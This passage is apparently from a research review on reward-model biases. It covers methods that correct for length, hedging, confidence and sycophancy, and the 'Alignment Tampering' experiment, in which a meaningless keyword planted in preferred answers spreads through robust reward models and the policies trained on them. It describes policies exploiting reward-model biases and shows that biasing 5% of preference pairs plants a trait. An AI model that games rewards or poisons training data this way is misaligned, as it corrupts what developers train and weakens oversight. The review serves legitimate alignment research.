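The correction worked well for hedging. Afterwards, all five reward models preferred the direct answer on questions they ranked correctly and the hedged answer on questions they got wrong. In best-of-n with 64 solutions to each maths problem, the length correction almost removed the average link between score and length, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and didn't change with the hedging correction.

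The response to labels of low, medium and high confidence was harder to correct. Removing it fully raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. The Llama model's response to the labels evidently contained useful information, which the edit removed. Agreement with the user was also hard to correct this way, for the same reason.

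A developer using either method has to decide in advance what to remove. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to automate that choice. BiasReducer first prepares an edit to the reward head for each of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the features twice, by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies up to four of the edits with the best combined rank. It needs no preference labels for the new answers.

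Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. Further training based on RRM gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. The 18-point gain came on pairs where the preferred answer has the less attractive style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, so the edited models still chose the wrong answer about half the time.

BiasReducer's team trained policies with GRPO, using an edited RM-Mistral as the reward model. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that was not involved in the training, graded the results.

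| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

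The edit prevented most of the padding that the original reward model encouraged, without lowering judged quality. But RM-Mistral was the model that improved most on the fixed tests after the edits, so this is a favourable case. The ranking measures how much the scores depend on a feature, not whether they should. For how-to questions, where lists help, the edit might remove a sensible preference for formatting. None of the seven features concerns relevance, truth or obedience.

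Correcting for style can still move a true answer above a false one if style caused the wrong ranking. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) reset under 2% of a reward model's neurons to their usual values, choosing those most closely linked to length, bold text and similar features. In their example, someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and a long answer full of bold text contains a made-up "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored this answer 0.016 above a short, correct one before the reset and 0.06 below it afterwards. The original gap was tiny, and the reset changed little across whole benchmarks.

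Stronger corrections have clearer drawbacks. Shinoda and colleagues also tried an older method that estimates how length affects the score and subtracts that effect. It raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the better answer was the plainer one, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer was the more stylish one.

### A keyword planted in the good answers

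In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested whether reward models built to resist hacking could ignore a meaningless feature that always accompanied good answers. They trained a policy so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the team paired the best answer with the worst.

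Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of the pairs, while only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12%. Yet when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings instead scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

The team then tried three more robust designs: RRM; InfoRM, which compresses the hidden state; and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. All three gave higher scores to answers with the keyword. The table shows the results of training the policy on these scores with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Before this training, 19.4% of the policy's answers contained the keyword. The win rate is against the original policy, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

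| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

RRM and InfoRM held the keyword back somewhat, but they held back quality too. In best-of-n, all three behaved almost identically.

RRM may have failed because its swapped pairs only teach the model that an answer to another prompt should lose, whether or not it mentions AI. They don't show which of two relevant answers is better, and in the original pairs the preferred answer is still more likely to mention AI. A model can therefore fit nearly all the data by checking relevance first and then giving relevant answers a bonus for mentioning AI.

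Some of the rise in the keyword would have happened even with a perfect reward model, because this policy's keyword answers really were better. Four outside reward models that preferred the keyword-free version of matched answers still raised the keyword's frequency in best-of-n. To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues trained ordinary policies, without the planted link, on scores from reward models that had learned from the tampered pairs. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The harm is smaller there, but in a further best-of-n test, making just 5% of the preference pairs favour the keyword was enough to spread it.

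Hahm's team also retrained the reward model repeatedly on fresh answers from the latest policy. By the fifth round, the retraining had largely stopped the keyword from spreading, because both answers in most new pairs contained it and the word no longer predicted the winner. The policy's answers also improved more slowly.

The experiment didn't include CARP, HARVE, BiasReducer or the corrections by Fein's team. CARP probably wouldn't help much, since the good answers likely fit their prompts at least as well as the poor ones. Fein's method looks better suited, because a developer who suspected the keyword could write matched answers with and without it and remove the difference. HARVE would need pairs in which a worse answer with the keyword had beaten a better one without it. The tampered data had only about six candidates in 5,120 pairs, so someone would have to notice the keyword first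 and write the rest.
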